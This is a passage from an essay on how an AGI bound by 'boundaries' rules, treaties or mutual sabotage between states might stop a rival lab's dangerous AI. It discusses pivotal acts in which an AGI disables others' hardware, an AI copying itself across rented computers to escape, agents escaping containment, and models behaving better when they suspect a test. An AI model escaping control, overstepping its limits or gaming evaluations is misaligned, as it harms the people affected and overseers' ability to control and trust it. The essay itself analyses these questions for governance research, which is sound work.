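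Waiting to see which way the grasshopper hops does not help, because a Markov blanket describes what a model implies before anyone knows the values of its variables. Once all the values are known, everything is trivially independent of everything else, so any set of regions would qualify as a blanket. The modeller could instead use variables that represent the grasshopper wherever it goes, but Demski pointed out that this requires having already found the grasshopper.

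John Wentworth replied that the blanket can consist of quantities calculated from regions, such as the temperature of the grasshopper's surface wherever that surface is, rather than a fixed set of regions. Demski came to accept that the objection had assumed too much, and withdrew his endorsement of the post. He still saw a problem with the reply, because Critch needs to separate inputs from outputs, which depends on cause and effect, and it is not obvious how these more loosely defined quantities would fit into a causal model. Another participant suggested building a simpler causal model on top of the physical one, so that changing something in one corresponded to changing something in the other.

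The difficulty hardly affects B's data centre, which stays in one place. It matters more for protecting people, who move about, and most of all at the escape stage. If B's system copied itself onto thousands of rented computers, its boundary would change whenever it took over a machine or gave one up. A's AGI could follow the boundary only if it could already recognise a copy and distinguish the system's processes from other customers' work on the same machines.

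More generally, *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, by Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues, argues that writers who apply Markov blankets to living things often confuse a statistical tool for reasoning about a model with a claim about where an organism physically ends. An independence that holds in one model may fail in another that describes the same objects in more detail. In the two-laboratory case, A's AGI would build the model, so B would have to trust its attacker to decide where B's boundary lay.

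## What an AI bound by boundaries may do about a dangerous third party

With a definition of boundaries, laboratory A's AGI could recognize when it was crossing one, but it would still not know what to do about laboratory B, whose system might soon cross everyone's boundaries. Critch's series on boundaries leaves this open. In his second post, from August 2022, he says little about pivotal acts except that planning one would mean violating a lot of boundaries. A commenter predicted that the series would not address the main points in dispute over such acts. Critch replied that by default the prediction was correct, though his mind could be changed. The commenter expected him to write a post comparing boundaries and pivotal acts, but did not expect it to convince them that boundaries were a key term for thinking about pivotal acts.

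The commenter had a point, because supporters of pivotal acts can agree that burning GPUs crosses boundaries. They think it would prevent something much worse. Both sides could agree on where the boundaries are and still disagree about which rule an AI should follow.

### Three rules for the same boundaries

At least three rules are possible:

- **The side constraint:** never cross a boundary without consent.
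- **The minimising rule:** keep the total number of crossings, by anyone, as low as possible.
- **The defence rule:** never cross a boundary except to stop someone who is already crossing one.

Nozick uses "side constraint" to mean a limit on what an agent may do that holds even when breaking it would prevent more breaches by others. He calls the approach of minimising total rights violations a "utilitarianism of rights". In his example, a mob will kill and burn its way through part of a town unless somebody punishes a man for the crime that enraged it, and an official knows the man is innocent. Punishing him would violate one person's rights but prevent the mob from violating many people's, so the minimising rule favours it and the side constraint forbids it. The defence rule would let the official use force against the mob but, on the natural reading, not against the innocent man, because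 he is not attacking anyone.

The table shows whether each rule lets A's AGI disable B's hardware, assuming that the rules protect B's machines as well as people and that B does not consent.

| Rule | Planning stage | Training stage | Escape stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side constraint | No | No | No |
| Minimising rule | Yes, unless a gentler method would cut the risk as much | The same as at the planning stage | Yes, if it would still reduce the harm |
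| Defence rule | No | Only if exposing people to the risk already counts as crossing their boundaries | Yes, for machines that the escaped system is using |

The defence rule is the hardest to apply. Whether it lets A act while B is still training its system depends on when a crossing begins. If the system could go from training to killing people without any further human decision, like the device with a countdown in Nozick's example, A could argue that B had already begun crossing. If a crossing begins only when the system first harms somebody, A must wait until then.

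A different problem arises at the escape stage if the system has copied itself onto thousands of rented computers, whose owners are not attacking anyone. If only an attacker loses protection, A's AGI needs the owners' consent to disable the machines. If the AGI may cross any boundary to stop an attacker, it can disable the machines of anyone in the way, and during an emergency it will act much as it would under the minimising rule.

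The rules also lead to different results when both laboratories have an AGI and both AGIs follow the same rule. If each estimates a 20% risk from the other, the minimising rule could require both to attack. Under the side constraint, neither would attack. Under the defence rule, they would fight only if one of them attacked or mistook something harmless for an attack, but if one attacked by mistake, the other would be entitled to fight back.

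### Why the minimising rule does not wait for an imminent threat

Suppose an act destroys chips belonging to 1,000 owners and removes a one-in-a-million risk of killing all 8 billion people. The expected number of crossings it prevents is

8,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 8,000.

The act causes 1,000 crossings and prevents 8,000, so the minimising rule requires it. This holds whether the deaths would come next week or in thirty years, and whether or not the 1,000 owners have done anything dangerous.

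The act would break even at a risk of one in 8 million. If the rule took severity into account and counted killing a person as 1,000 times worse than destroying someone's chips, the break-even risk would fall to one in 8 billion. Hardly any laboratory could show that its work was safer than that.

The minimising rule includes a version of the necessity condition. It favours warning B over attacking B if the warning would work equally well. But a tiny difference in effectiveness is enough to make it favour the attack. If an attack would leave the risk 0.01 percentage points lower than a warning would, it would prevent 800,000 more expected deaths.

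The rule also applies to A's own AGI. If it has a one-in-100,000 chance of killing everyone, leaving it on causes 80,000 expected boundary crossings, so it should switch itself off unless staying on prevents more than that. An AGI that was too confident in itself would get this calculation wrong in its own favour.

Davidad's *A list of core AI safety problems* (2023) proposes capping the probability of success for which an AI gets credit, for example at 98%. Without a cap, an AI in an uncertain world can nearly always make success slightly more likely by gaining more power. The cap removes the most absurd demands of the minimising rule but does not protect B. An AI with a 98% cap would ignore the one-in-a-million risk, because the chance of avoiding catastrophe is already above 98%. It would not ignore B, whose system lowers that chance to 80%.

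### Where davidad's proposals fit

Davidad's deontic sufficiency hypothesis is that an AI could keep humanity safe by following a limited set of rules, without understanding most of what people value. ("Deontic" means concerned with duties and prohibitions.) In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022), davidad proposes that there is some list of features of the world's course that people can understand, each of which scores zero at best and less when something goes wrong. He proposes that an AI could feasibly keep every score near zero, and that humanity would then very probably survive. He hoped that boundaries would help to supply the list. Kolly and Segerie, in *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (2023), report his analogy that someone who knows nothing about music can still protect people's ears by keeping the sound below 80 decibels.

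In this form, the hypothesis concerns what happens to the world, whoever causes it. If B's system killed people, the scores would fall sharply even though A's AGI had done nothing. An AGI ordered to keep the scores near zero would therefore have a reason to stop B. But under a footnote by davidad, only the effects of the AI's own actions would count for a fixed period after it starts work, while it builds infrastructure on a planetary scale.

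The rule in the early period is close to the side constraint, and the rule in the later period is closer to the minimising rule. A's AGI would have little reason to attack B at first. It would have one as soon as the early period ended, and by then it would also have infrastructure all over the planet.

Even then, the hypothesis would not clearly imply that it should attack. Davidad wants every score near zero, so if B's boundary has its own score, saving other people does not cancel the harm to B. He assumes that some course of action keeps all the scores near zero. If B rejects every peaceful offer, there may be no such course, and the hypothesis would not determine which score to sacrifice.

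Under his formula about defending the boundaries of sentient beings, the AI has to defend boundaries as well as respect them. The formula fits either the defence rule or the minimising rule, depending on how early defence may begin. In tweets from 2022 and 2023 he imagined a "night watchman", an AI that could credibly threaten force but would perhaps do nothing except defend boundaries, including those of aggressors. Such an AI would presumably protect B from A as well as everyone from B's system.

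Davidad also suggested judging the night watchman by the citizen whose boundaries suffer the worst violation, instead of adding up violations. Suppose losing one's chips scores −1 and being killed scores −1,000. With a one-in-a-million risk to everyone, the worst-off citizen's expected score is −0.001 if the night watchman does nothing and −1 if it destroys the chips. The night watchman would therefore leave the 1,000 owners alone, because the number of people at risk no longer matters. But B's 20% risk gives an expected score of −200, so the night watchman would still disable B's hardware before any attack. He meant this rule for the time after the most acute danger from AI had passed, so it leaves open how to get through that danger.

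A later and more detailed proposal, *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, would have the major powers agree on the duties of one superintelligence that keeps the peace. If Russia prepared to invade Poland, the superintelligence would first warn Russia that the invasion would fail and then, if Russia continued, destroy Russian weapons without injuring anyone. This is roughly the defence rule with a broad idea of imminence. But the superintelligence would also audit or prevent any training run that might produce a rival to it. A training run may not have crossed anyone's boundary, so the superintelligence's authority over B would have to come from an agreement that B's government had signed. The proposal also allows that the powers might exempt an invasion of Taiwan to win China's support, which would leave the people who most needed protection without it.

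In Davidad's architecture, the AI would also have a goal beyond obeying limits. Kolly and Segerie explain that most of the wishes people gave the AI would be prohibitions, such as not raising anybody's chance of dying, but some would describe the "pivotal process" it was meant to carry out. Their two examples of such a process are "nanobots everywhere" and a very persuasive chatbot. The prohibitions would therefore limit how the AI pursued an aim people had chosen separately.

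In *A list of core AI safety problems*, davidad accepts that such a process needs dangerous capabilities. He says governments must negotiate its aims internationally, though they need not form a world government. He would score the AI's whole course of action, not just the final result, because otherwise the ends might always justify the means. To stop someone else from deploying an unsafe superintelligence first, he proposes worldwide limits on computing power and a system to monitor them. Those limits, rather than the AI's own judgement about boundaries, would therefore stop B.

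This plan needs B's cooperation early. Kolly and Segerie estimate that the major laboratories would have to stop developing larger models for at least a year, which is longer than A's nine-month lead. The method of reaching agreement is also disputed. Davidad would start the bargaining from what each party could expect if a randomly chosen person dictated the AI's goals. A commenter objected that a few fanatics who wanted heretics tortured could then extract terrible concessions, because everyone else would give up a great deal to keep a fanatic from setting those goals. An agreement reached this way resembles consent under threat.

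Davidad took this work to ARIA, a British government research agency, where it became the Safeguarded AI programme. The original hope was for wide agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind mathematically verified "gatekeepers". By May 2026, Ammann had concluded in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international consensus on this was less likely, and the programme turned to making society more resilient. One kind of safety rule the programme aims to be able to verify caps the probability that a system causes harm, compared with what would happen if the system did nothing. Under that rule, A's AGI would not be at fault for a catastrophe that B would have caused anyway.

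### What the strictest rule still permits

An AGI that obeyed the side constraint could do a good deal about B. It could:

- warn B, B's government and the people at risk;
- publish its evidence, or show it to trusted experts if publication would help others build a dangerous system;
- strengthen the defences of anyone who agreed;
- refuse to work for B or sell it anything;
- disable machines with their owners' consent or, on some readings, at the lawful request of a government.

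Much of Safeguarded AI's work is now strengthening defences. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), davidad explains that power grids, water systems and air traffic control once used dedicated wires for connections that now run over the internet. His leading idea for a first demonstration was a firewall with a mathematical proof that it works. Such a proof covers every case within its assumptions, including cases that people writing ordinary tests might not think of. If B's system escaped, these firewalls could keep it out of a power station without anyone touching B's machines. They would not stop it from persuading an engineer to let it in, or from designing a disease.

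A's AGI could also limit what B's system could reach. Mark Miller, a computer scientist who works on secure systems, favours designs that give each program only the permissions it needs. According to *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*, he thinks safety comes from good security, not from an absence of threats. If the owners of the world's data centres adopted such designs, an escaped system could take over fewer computers.

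Lawful requests are less straightforward than consent. Suppose a court in B's country orders the laboratory to close, B refuses, and the government asks A's AGI to cut off the machines. If boundaries are whatever an outside observer can detect, the AGI must refuse, because B has not consented. If local law defines them, the court's order has removed the protection from B's machines and the AGI may help. The second reading seems better for a society with fair courts, but where the law is unjust, it would allow the AGI to act unjustly.

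A warning can also turn into a threat. The AGI may tell B that its neighbours have installed defences and that an attack on them would fail. But it may not tell B to close or lose its chips, because it could carry out that threat only by crossing B's boundary. The proposed warning to Russia is both a warning and a threat, because the night watchman would be ready to destroy the weapons.

### Catastrophes allowed through omission

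Under the side constraint, A's AGI must sometimes let B's system kill people whom the AGI could have saved. The expected loss from the constraint is smaller than the whole danger from B, because the AGI can still use every permitted method to reduce that danger. If these methods would reduce the risk from 20% to 8%, and an attack would reduce it to 5%, the constraint adds three percentage points of risk, or 240 million expected deaths, which is still a terrible loss if the estimates are right.

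A commenter on *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* gave two counterexamples to a simple rule of respecting boundaries. One was killing Hitler in 1940, which most people would consider right. That example counts against the side constraint but not the defence rule, because Hitler was already waging war.

The other example is harder for both rules. An AI takes over running the whole economy, waits until people have forgotten how to run it themselves, and then stops maintaining the machines that keep them alive. They die, although the AI has not entered anybody's body or home. Lakin, who compiled the page, replied that if the AI had promised to support people, breaking the promise would be a kind of theft. This reply would cover A's AGI if A had contracted to defend a country against B's system and then withdrew, but not if A had never promised anyone protection. Lakin also considered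 a rule of minimising net violations, but disliked how close it came to utilitarianism.

An AI could also do great harm itself without crossing a boundary. In davidad's *AI Neorealism* (2022), one route to catastrophe is an "economic squeeze", in which AI systems acquire nearly all the means of production through individually innocent transactions. People then lose most of their influence over the future. Davidad thinks this could happen even if the systems had learned not to use force against humans.

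A could stop B by the same method. Its AGI could earn enormous sums, buy most of the world's advanced chips and hire B's engineers at ten times their salaries. The sellers and engineers would all have consented. This could be a pivotal act that even the side constraint permits, but A would end up with much of the power that makes the forceful version alarming. Davidad would add a guarantee that everyone keeps enough resources for at least their previous standard of living. That would prevent people from starving but would not stop A from dominating the chip supply.

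Despite these drawbacks, there are good reasons to prefer a limit on the AI's own conduct. Other people can check whether A's AGI disabled a machine much more easily than its estimate of what B would have done. Such a limit also makes the AGI less frightening to rivals. *AI Neorealism* describes a future in which attack is easier than defence and military AIs cannot make credible promises to one another, partly because their owners can change their instructions. Each side then has a reason to strike first. If B could verify that A's AGI would never cross its boundary, whatever A ordered, B would have one less reason to attack or rush.

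The defence rule keeps some of these advantages and can save more people than the side constraint, because the AGI is allowed to act once people are under attack. Whether that is soon enough depends on the speed of the attack. If B's system needed weeks to do serious damage, waiting until it first crossed a boundary might lead to few deaths. If it could kill everyone at once, as Yudkowsky expects, the defence rule would save no more people than the side constraint.

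### The rules that developers publish

No leading developer uses Critch's definition of boundaries, but several publish rules for their models. Most of the firm limits in these rules apply to the model's own conduct.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes how the company wants its Claude models to think and behave. Most of it asks for judgement, but it also contains a few "hard constraints", which rule out especially high-stakes behaviours entirely, such as providing meaningful help with a bioweapons attack (Fortune, 2026). The constitution explicitly states that these constraints restrict what Claude does and are not goals for it to promote. Claude must not help to make a bioweapon, but the constraint does not require it to do whatever would prevent others from making one. One advantage is that Claude can always obey all the constraints at once by refusing to act.

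The same pattern appears in the constitution's highest priority, which Lawfare quotes as "not undermining appropriate human mechanisms" for overseeing AI. An AI that aimed to maximise human oversight everywhere might attack B for escaping its government's control, whereas an AI that must not undermine oversight only has to leave the overseers alone. Another hard constraint forbids Claude to help anyone seize an extreme and illegitimate degree of control over society. A pivotal act such as disabling the world's advanced computing without other countries' agreement would probably count as seizing such control.

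One aim of the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for its models, is to prevent the models from causing serious harm (OpenAI, 2025). This again concerns the models' own effects. OpenAI was more explicit in March 2026, when it explained that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". Models should instead follow a chain of command that includes the Model Spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. A model that attacked B on its own initiative to benefit humanity would be acting against this policy.

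Both companies are therefore closer to the side constraint than to the minimising rule. But their rules protect B less than a true boundary rule would, because they forbid only certain kinds of conduct and otherwise depend heavily on people's instructions. If A's managers ordered an attack on B, a model with these rules would refuse only if the order broke one of its firm limits or it judged that it should refuse. A could also train a special model without the limits, since Anthropic wrote its constitution for the Claude models it makes generally available.

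### Whether an AGI would keep to its limits

A rule protects B only if the AGI obeys it, and models do not always stay within the limits their developers intend. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had escaped an environment that OpenAI meant to contain them.

An AGI might also know where a boundary lies and cross it anyway. For example, it might correctly say, when asked, that hacking an uninvolved person's computer would harm that person, but still hack one whenever a task seems to require it. A better definition of boundaries would not fix that, because the AGI already recognises the harm.

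Even rare failures would matter in an AGI that had to police the world's computers for years. If the AGI had a 3% chance of crossing a limit at each opportunity, independently of the others, it would have about a 50% chance of doing so at least once in 23 opportunities and about a 95% chance in 100 opportunities.

A could easily underestimate this chance, because it could not rehearse a worldwide attack on computing and would have to rely on tests that its AGI might recognise. Some models produce text during a test suggesting that they may be in one, and a model that suspects this may behave better than it otherwise would.

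These tests also measure only whether a model stays within limits its operators want it to keep. In the two-laboratory case, A's managers might want their AGI to cross B's boundary. B would then need assurance that A had built the limit into the AGI and could not remove it.

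## Treaties and deterrence: preventive force in the hands of states

Governments already have inspectors, sanctions, military hackers and missiles, and could use these to stop laboratory B and every project like it. Nobody would then have to trust laboratory A's AGI with an attack, which removes the least certain part of a pivotal act, the need for an aligned AGI. But governments would still be using force against research that had hurt no one. Most of the other objections therefore depend on who agreed to the rules and who decides whether someone has broken them.

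### From pivotal acts to treaties

In 2022 Yudkowsky argued that the first developers of AGI would have to stop the others themselves. A year later, in *TIME*, he called for an international moratorium on the most advanced AI development. If a country outside the agreement violated it, the signatories should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", as MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) quotes him. An airstrike would destroy GPUs, as a pivotal act would. But states would announce the rule in advance and obey it themselves, and an air force would carry out the strike.

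His institute moved in the same direction, turning towards policy and public outreach in its *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. One reader welcomed the change, arguing that alignment research was unlikely to keep up with AI and that slowing AI down was the only option left. Four members of MIRI's technical governance team then drafted a complete treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt work towards superintelligence, possibly for decades.

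The draft is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's earlier argument that people would already have stopped dangerous projects if they could do it without AGI. Scher and colleagues think their plan would be technically sufficient today and lacks only political will. They also think developers are not on track to solve alignment in time. The turn to treaties therefore seems to come more from pessimism about alignment than from new confidence in governments.

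### What the draft agreement forbids and permits

The draft bans any training run that uses more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, a limit that some well-known models had already passed by 2025. Runs above 10^22 operations would need approval and monitoring. Owners would have to keep AI chips in a monitored facility if together they had more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025.

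The draft also restricts research, because better algorithms have been reducing the computing needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a system that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and could then be trained without approval.

Article XII, on "Protective Actions", provides for force. Any member state may act if it has credible evidence that a state or anyone else is working towards superintelligence in breach of the rules, or imminently intends to. The target does not have to be a member. The procedure is as follows:

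- Except in an emergency, members first try milder measures such as sanctions, freezing assets, refusing visas and appealing to the UN Security Council.
- A state may then sabotage the project through computer networks, seize its chips, or destroy its hardware by military action. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and the state may not use it to take territory or change a government.
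- The acting state publishes a statement that identifies its targets and the conditions on which it will stop. It may delay this for security reasons.
- It must stop when the coalition certifies that the forbidden work has ended, when the target has verifiably given up or destroyed the chips, or when the acting state itself concludes that the threat is over.
- An Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China, reviews the action afterwards. If the action was unjustified, the council can respond with measures such as calling for sanctions.

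In the two-laboratory case, A would be the first to break the rules, because it has already built an AGI. B might break them as early as the planning stage, if its engineers did restricted research or gathered chips outside a monitored facility. Under Article XII, states could use force much earlier than the law of self-defence now allows, because the forbidden work would have to be imminent rather than an attack.

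In return, enforcement of a fixed limit would rest on better evidence, because inspectors can count chips and measure electricity use, while nobody can measure the 20% chance that B's system will kill everyone. A fixed limit also leaves a government less room to exaggerate the danger from a competitor.

But one member is still enough to start an attack, so the unilateralist's curse remains. If 20 members had the means to strike, and each had an independent 2% chance of misreading the evidence, there would be a 33% chance that at least one struck by mistake. The draft tries to prevent this with a fast dispute procedure. An accused state must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. Scher and colleagues hope that other members will wait for a ruling, but they are not required to. Under Buchanan and Keohane's scheme for preventive war, a state would at least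 have to present its evidence before acting.

### States that sign and states that do not

A state that signed the treaty would have agreed in advance that others might disable its hardware. Such consent can make force lawful, so the treaty is a large improvement on A's plan.

Still, consent given years earlier can be a poor safeguard. When Cyprus became independent in 1960, it signed a treaty that let Britain, Greece and Turkey each take action to restore the island's constitutional order. Turkey cited the treaty when it invaded in 1974, after a coup backed by Greece. The Security Council demanded an immediate end to foreign military intervention, but Turkish troops have remained. Article XII forbids permanent occupation, but the other members would have to enforce that ban against a state that had just used force.

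A treaty binds only its members, so using force against states that never signed requires a separate legal basis. The draft appeals to self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter and adds that the speed of the threat may make pre-emptive action necessary. But exceeding a limit that other countries have agreed on does not make a training run an armed attack. As precedents, Scher and colleagues cite Stuxnet, the strikes on Iran in June 2025 and the bombing of Iraq in 1998 after it obstructed weapons inspectors. Although states have taken such action, these cases do not establish that it is legal.

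A member may withdraw on 12 months' notice. During that time it must hand over or disable its large groups of chips, and afterwards it remains a possible target. The draft's precedent is North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and came under UN sanctions after its nuclear test in 2006. But the Security Council imposed those sanctions under its own power to bind every UN member, not under the treaty.

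Since the coalition could use force against both members and outsiders, a reluctant government might sign mainly to get a say in the rules. If it signed to stop the coalition from bombing its data centres, its consent would mean little, and the treaty might not bind it.

### What the Security Council could authorise

The Security Council could give states authority over countries outside a treaty, which the treaty itself cannot do. Chapter VII of the UN Charter lets the Council act against any threat to the peace, which need not be an armed attack or even deliberate. In 2014 the Council called the Ebola epidemic in West Africa a threat to international peace and security. It could say the same of an unsafe AGI project that was still being planned, so nobody would have to show that an attack was imminent.

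The Council could then order B's government to admit inspectors and could require all UN members to stop selling it chips. If these measures failed or were clearly inadequate, the Council could authorise states to use force, as it did in 1990 to drive Iraq out of Kuwait.

Such a decision needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it. Under Chapter VII, a permanent member can vote even on a dispute it is involved in, so if B were in China, China could block any action against B. Since most of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and China, the Council is least able to act where the most dangerous projects are likely to be.

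The draft agreement would reduce this problem if the United States and China both wanted it to work, because neither would then veto action against an outsider. The other three permanent members still could. The veto can also prolong the use of force, because if the Council authorised a campaign without an end date, one permanent member could block every later attempt to stop it.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

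Governments might stop one another even without a treaty. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang predicted that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence alone. Each would threaten to sabotage a rival's project, and would do so if necessary. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that discourages nuclear powers from attacking each other.

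In nuclear deterrence, each side threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state would act before its rival's project succeeded. Any capable state could sabotage any other, though most discussion concerns the United States and China. In AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja give the clearest trigger as an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves, each generation designing the next. A rival would start with a small step, such as secretly spoiling a training run, and could move on to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI.

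Supporters of deterrence expect it to be stable because AI projects are easy to find and damage. The largest data centres cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that they are hard to put underground. If each government knows that the other could wreck its attempt to build superintelligence first, neither has much reason to try, and both have a reason to accept inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise states not to protect their data centres so heavily that rivals see it as a drastic escalation.

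A bid for a pivotal act is the kind of project MAIM would stop. A's plan requires a lead so large that nobody can resist, and under MAIM, every other government is supposed to attack before anyone has such a lead. A might promise to disable chips and do nothing else, but rivals could not check this until it was too late to respond, and it may already be too late once A has a working AGI.

### Whether the threat of sabotage would work

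Critics doubt that states would know when to act. David Abecassis's essay on MAIM for MIRI points out that AI takes over research gradually, so a developer can approach the red line in steps too small to justify an attack. The speed-up that METR found at Anthropic is one such step. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague threats can deter too. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without defining "sufficiently", and nobody has taken down the US power grid. But a recursion might be harder to notice than a national blackout, because it could begin inside one company's computers.

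Inspections would help, and AI Frontiers expects the threat of sabotage to persuade states to allow them. Abecassis objects that this is circular, because a government needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat. The government could avoid this problem by threatening something other than the AI project, but that would be closer to ordinary blackmail and more likely to start a war.

Sabotage may also delay a project without stopping it. Developers watch training runs closely and can go back to the last good copy. In war games that Abecassis took part in, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, and both projects continued more slowly.

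The political scientist Iskander Rehman and colleagues make the more basic objection that a state loses its AI programme whether it gives in to the threat or is sabotaged. Suppose a government values superintelligence at 100 and the project costs 10. If sabotage works 80% of the time, racing is still worth 10 on average (20% of 100, minus the cost), and stopping is worth nothing. The threat deters this government only if sabotage works more than 90% of the time or leads to some further punishment.

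Hendrycks and Khoja answer that even an undeterred rival would have to spend heavily on protection and would reveal its intentions by refusing to negotiate. That is a good case for sabotage as a way to gain time, but a weaker case that it would bring a stable peace, because the further punishments that might deter a determined state are also the most likely to lead to war.

Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that MAIM lacks what makes nuclear deterrence work. One difficulty is that the victim of secret sabotage may not know who did it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this does not matter, since the sabotage wrecks the training run whoever is responsible. But it does matter for keeping the peace, because the victim might retaliate against the wrong country.

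Governments may also be unwilling to use force. Writing in October 2026, Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. Superintelligence does not exist yet, and officials may dismiss it as science fiction. But Rendall and colleagues add that either state might risk nuclear war, as the United States did over Soviet missiles in Cuba, if it could see the other side's AI rapidly improving itself.

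The same doubt applies to Article XII. A coalition might bomb a data centre in a small country, but it would hesitate to bomb one in Russia, or in China if China withdrew. Both schemes are most credible against states that cannot hit back, and those states are unlikely to be leading AI development.

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, gives rough probabilities for the usual example, in which the United States leads. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If it does, he gives a 60% chance that China will sabotage American AI enough to delay it by at least six months. If that happens, he gives a 60% chance that the United States will back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three happen. Raising each estimate by ten percentage points would give 39%, and lowering each by ten would give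 15%.

Delaney separates this forecast from the question of whether MAIM would be good. Someone who thinks alignment needs many more years may accept some risk of war to gain that time. Supporters of MAIM might leave American laboratories less secure than they could be, so that China could see the work there and would not need missiles to stop it. A serious drawback is that weak security also helps criminals and terrorists who want to steal a dangerous system.

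The table compares the two schemes with the act A is considering.

| Question | Laboratory's pivotal act | Draft agreement | Mutual sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who authorises the force? | A's managers | Any member state. The Executive Council reviews the action afterwards. | Each government for itself |
| Who has consented? | Nobody outside A | Members, but not states that never signed | Nobody, unless rivals agree on red lines |
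| What warning does the target get? | Probably none, since a warning would let B protect its hardware | Sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council, except in an emergency | Red lines, if states announce any, and minor sabotage before serious attacks |
| What ends the force? | A's own decision, perhaps after many years | Proof that the work has stopped or the chips are gone, or the acting state's decision | The rival gives up or accepts inspections, but no outside body decides |

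The draft agreement has the best answers, at least for states that join. Its limits on each use of force are much stricter than A's, but members could keep striking new projects for as long as the agreement lasted.

### How a leading state could reassure its rivals

States have less reason to attack a rival that leads in AI if they do not fear it. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider how the United States could show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival, even if it became able to. They think a state can work to earn trust, and that Hendrycks and Khoja are therefore too quick to assume that states cannot trust each other with superintelligence.

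One approach is to send costly signals, which an aggressive state would be unwilling to send. For example, a president could make a public promise and would lose credibility by breaking it. Patell and Guest see two problems. First, a state whose lead would let it dominate the world might not care about its reputation, so an aggressive leader could promise restraint, wait, and then break the promise. Second, intentions change. A new president may want different things, and so may the same president once domination becomes possible.

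The other approach, called a foreclosure guarantee, makes an attack difficult or impossible. The rules an AI follows could include respect for other countries' sovereignty. Delaney suggests a rule against helping to overthrow foreign governments, and a second rule requiring the AI to block attempts to build a successor that lacks this safeguard. He doubts that the United States would accept such tight limits on itself.

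Reassurance may not need to be perfect. A rival cannot be sure that domination is possible, that the United States will achieve it, or that it would use it. Suppose China puts these chances at 50%, 50% and 40%, which makes the overall danger of domination 10%. If American promises reduced the last figure to 20%, the danger would fall to 5%. That might be enough to prevent war if China would fight over a 10% danger but not a 5% one.

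A laboratory that planned a pivotal act would undo much of this work, even if its government had no part in the plan. Patell and Guest cite a finding that Chinese military researchers repeatedly linked the achievements of Google DeepMind, a private company, to American state power. If A disabled B's chips, China's government would lose a great deal of independence, because it could no longer decide what computers the country may use. A might say that this does not threaten China's survival, but China could not be sure that A would stop there.

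### When a moratorium would serve a state's own interest

A treaty would need less force if most states wanted to obey it anyway. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use a mathematical model to ask when a selfish state would want to obey. Two states each choose whether to race or pause, and one may have a lead. The winner's superintelligence has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe for both states if the winner raced, and no chance if it paused. But pausing makes a state less likely to win.

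Winning safely is worth 1. Losing to a safe rival is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, and a catastrophe costs *C*. If the other state pauses, a state does best to pause too when

*C* ≥ *W*(1 − *P*)(1 − *e*^(−(1 − *s*)/*σ*)) / (1 − *s*) − 1.

Here *P* is the state's chance of winning if both make the same choice, *s* is the chance that racing is safe (0.85), and *σ* measures how uncertain the technology is. For two equal states with everything at stake (*P* = 0.5, *W* = 1) and *σ* = 0.1, the condition becomes *C* ≥ 1.6, which means that neither state gains by breaking a joint pause if a catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good.

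That condition seems easy to meet when the catastrophe could be human extinction. But if *C* is no higher than about 8.9, a joint race is also stable, because a state that expects its rival to race does best to race too. Roussel and colleagues call this the world of "Trust". Inspections and reassurance matter most in this world, since both states would rather pause if they could rely on each other. Above 8.9, each state would pause whatever the other did.

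The result depends heavily on how dangerous officials think racing is. In the model, a smaller risk also means a smaller gain in speed. If officials instead expected the same gain in speed but put the risk at 1%, *C* would have to reach about 38 for a joint pause to be stable, with the other values unchanged.

Roussel and colleagues argue that concern is growing, citing opinion polls, the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in Britain and President Biden's executive order of the same year. But President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so the trend is less steady than they suggest.

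The model's assumptions are also more favorable to a moratorium than real conditions would be. A state that pauses can still win the race, only more slowly and without risk, so the model compares careful development with reckless development. The draft agreement would require a much greater sacrifice, since nobody would build superintelligence for perhaps decades. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge other simplifications: there are only two states, each makes a single choice, and the race ends as soon as one succeeds. They expect that more competitors would make a pause harder to sustain.

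A large lead produces a different result, closer to the two-laboratory case. Suppose the leader would win 90% of the time if both made the same choice. With *C* between about 1 and 3.7, the leader's best choice is to pause, but the other state's is to race, because cutting corners is its only real chance of winning. No promise by the leader would change that. The other state would stop only if someone penalized racing or rewarded pausing, and the model does not include sanctions, force, or an offer to share what a safe superintelligence would produce.
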